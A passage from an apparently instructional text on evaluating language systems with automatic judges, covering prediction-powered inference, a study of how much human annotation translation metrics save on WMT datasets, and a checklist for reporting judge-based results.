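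Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. In mathematics, the judge's $J$ didn't differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were almost equal. Finding a difference in error rates is therefore a reason not to share a correction, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the check finds no difference.

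### Combining many judge scores with a few human ones

The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It doesn't use the human result itself, such as A winning 80 of 200 pairs. Prediction-powered inference starts from that result and uses the judge to make it more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for any kind of machine prediction. The method's confidence intervals are valid however poor the predictions are.

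If people score $L$ texts and the judge scores those and $U$ others, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} F_j - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} F_j\right)$$

where $Y$ is a human score, $F$ is a judge score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. The difference in brackets shows whether the human-labelled sample was unusual. Suppose the judge picks A in 60% of the 2,000 other pairs but in 64% of the 200 labelled ones. The labelled sample probably happened to favour A, so with a $\lambda$ of 0.45 the estimate falls from 40% to 38.2%.

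If the labelled texts are a random sample, the difference in brackets averages zero, so a biased judge doesn't bias the result. This is no longer guaranteed if the team labels only difficult texts. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's, and is close to zero for a useless judge. In our example, the best value is about 0.45, which narrows the interval from 33–47% to 34–46%.

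Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to translation. For two systems, $Y$ becomes the difference between their human scores on the same source segment, and $F$ the difference between their metric scores. When there are many more unlabelled segments than labelled ones, the share of human annotation saved is approximately

$$\text{saving} \approx r^2$$

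where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of differences. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the annotation, and 0.5 saves 25%.

They estimated the saving on six WMT datasets, averaged over all pairs of systems. GEMBA, the prompted judge in the last column, uses GPT-4.

| Dataset | Best metric | Saving | Saving with BLEU | Saving with GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% | – |
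| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% | – |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | COMETKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 6.9% |

A team that needed 1,000 human-scored segments would still need between 814 and 907 with the best metric. A metric can rank whole systems well and still save little human scoring. For Japanese to English, GEMBA had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.945, among the highest, but saved only 6%. The study tested only metrics from 2024 or earlier. The best judges at WMT 2026 followed differences between translations more closely and may save more.

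Intervals based on GEMBA alone, without any human scores, should have contained the true difference between systems 95% of the time but did so only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

Having people score both systems on the same source segments often saved more annotation than using any metric did. When people scored the two systems on different segments, the variance of the human-only comparison was 16% to 181% higher, depending on the dataset, so using the same segments saved about 14% to 64% of the annotation.

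The method is less reliable with very few human scores. In one simulation with 20 labelled segments, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them up to 12% of the time. For small samples, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which kept the rate close to 5%. They treat each human score as correct, so the intervals don't include uncertainty from disagreement between raters. This omission matters more for stories, where another group of readers might prefer the other system.

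### What a report using a judge should state

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge-based results covers the correction and its uncertainty. Readers also need to know how the judge worked and how the team tested it.

| Detail | What to include |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, dates of use, temperature and reasoning settings, and any relation to the systems under test |
| Prompt | Full wording, rubric and examples, and how the team chose them |
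| Order | Whether the judge saw each pair in both orders, how often its verdict changed, and how the team counted those cases |
| Human sample | Number of texts and how the team selected them, plus the other details that any human evaluation should report |
| Agreement with people | Results for each criterion and language, at item level and system level, with any $\varepsilon$ or pass mark |
| Correction | Raw and corrected results, the method, the judge's error rates for each system, and whether systems shared a correction |
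| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and whether they cover the choice of texts, the human sample and repeated runs of the judge |

For the example with 200 human labels, the main result could be reported as: "The judge chose A in 60% of 2,000 pairs. People chose A in 40% of another 200 randomly selected pairs, and combining the two sources gives an estimate of 40% (95% interval 34–46%)." If the judge's error rates are high or differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
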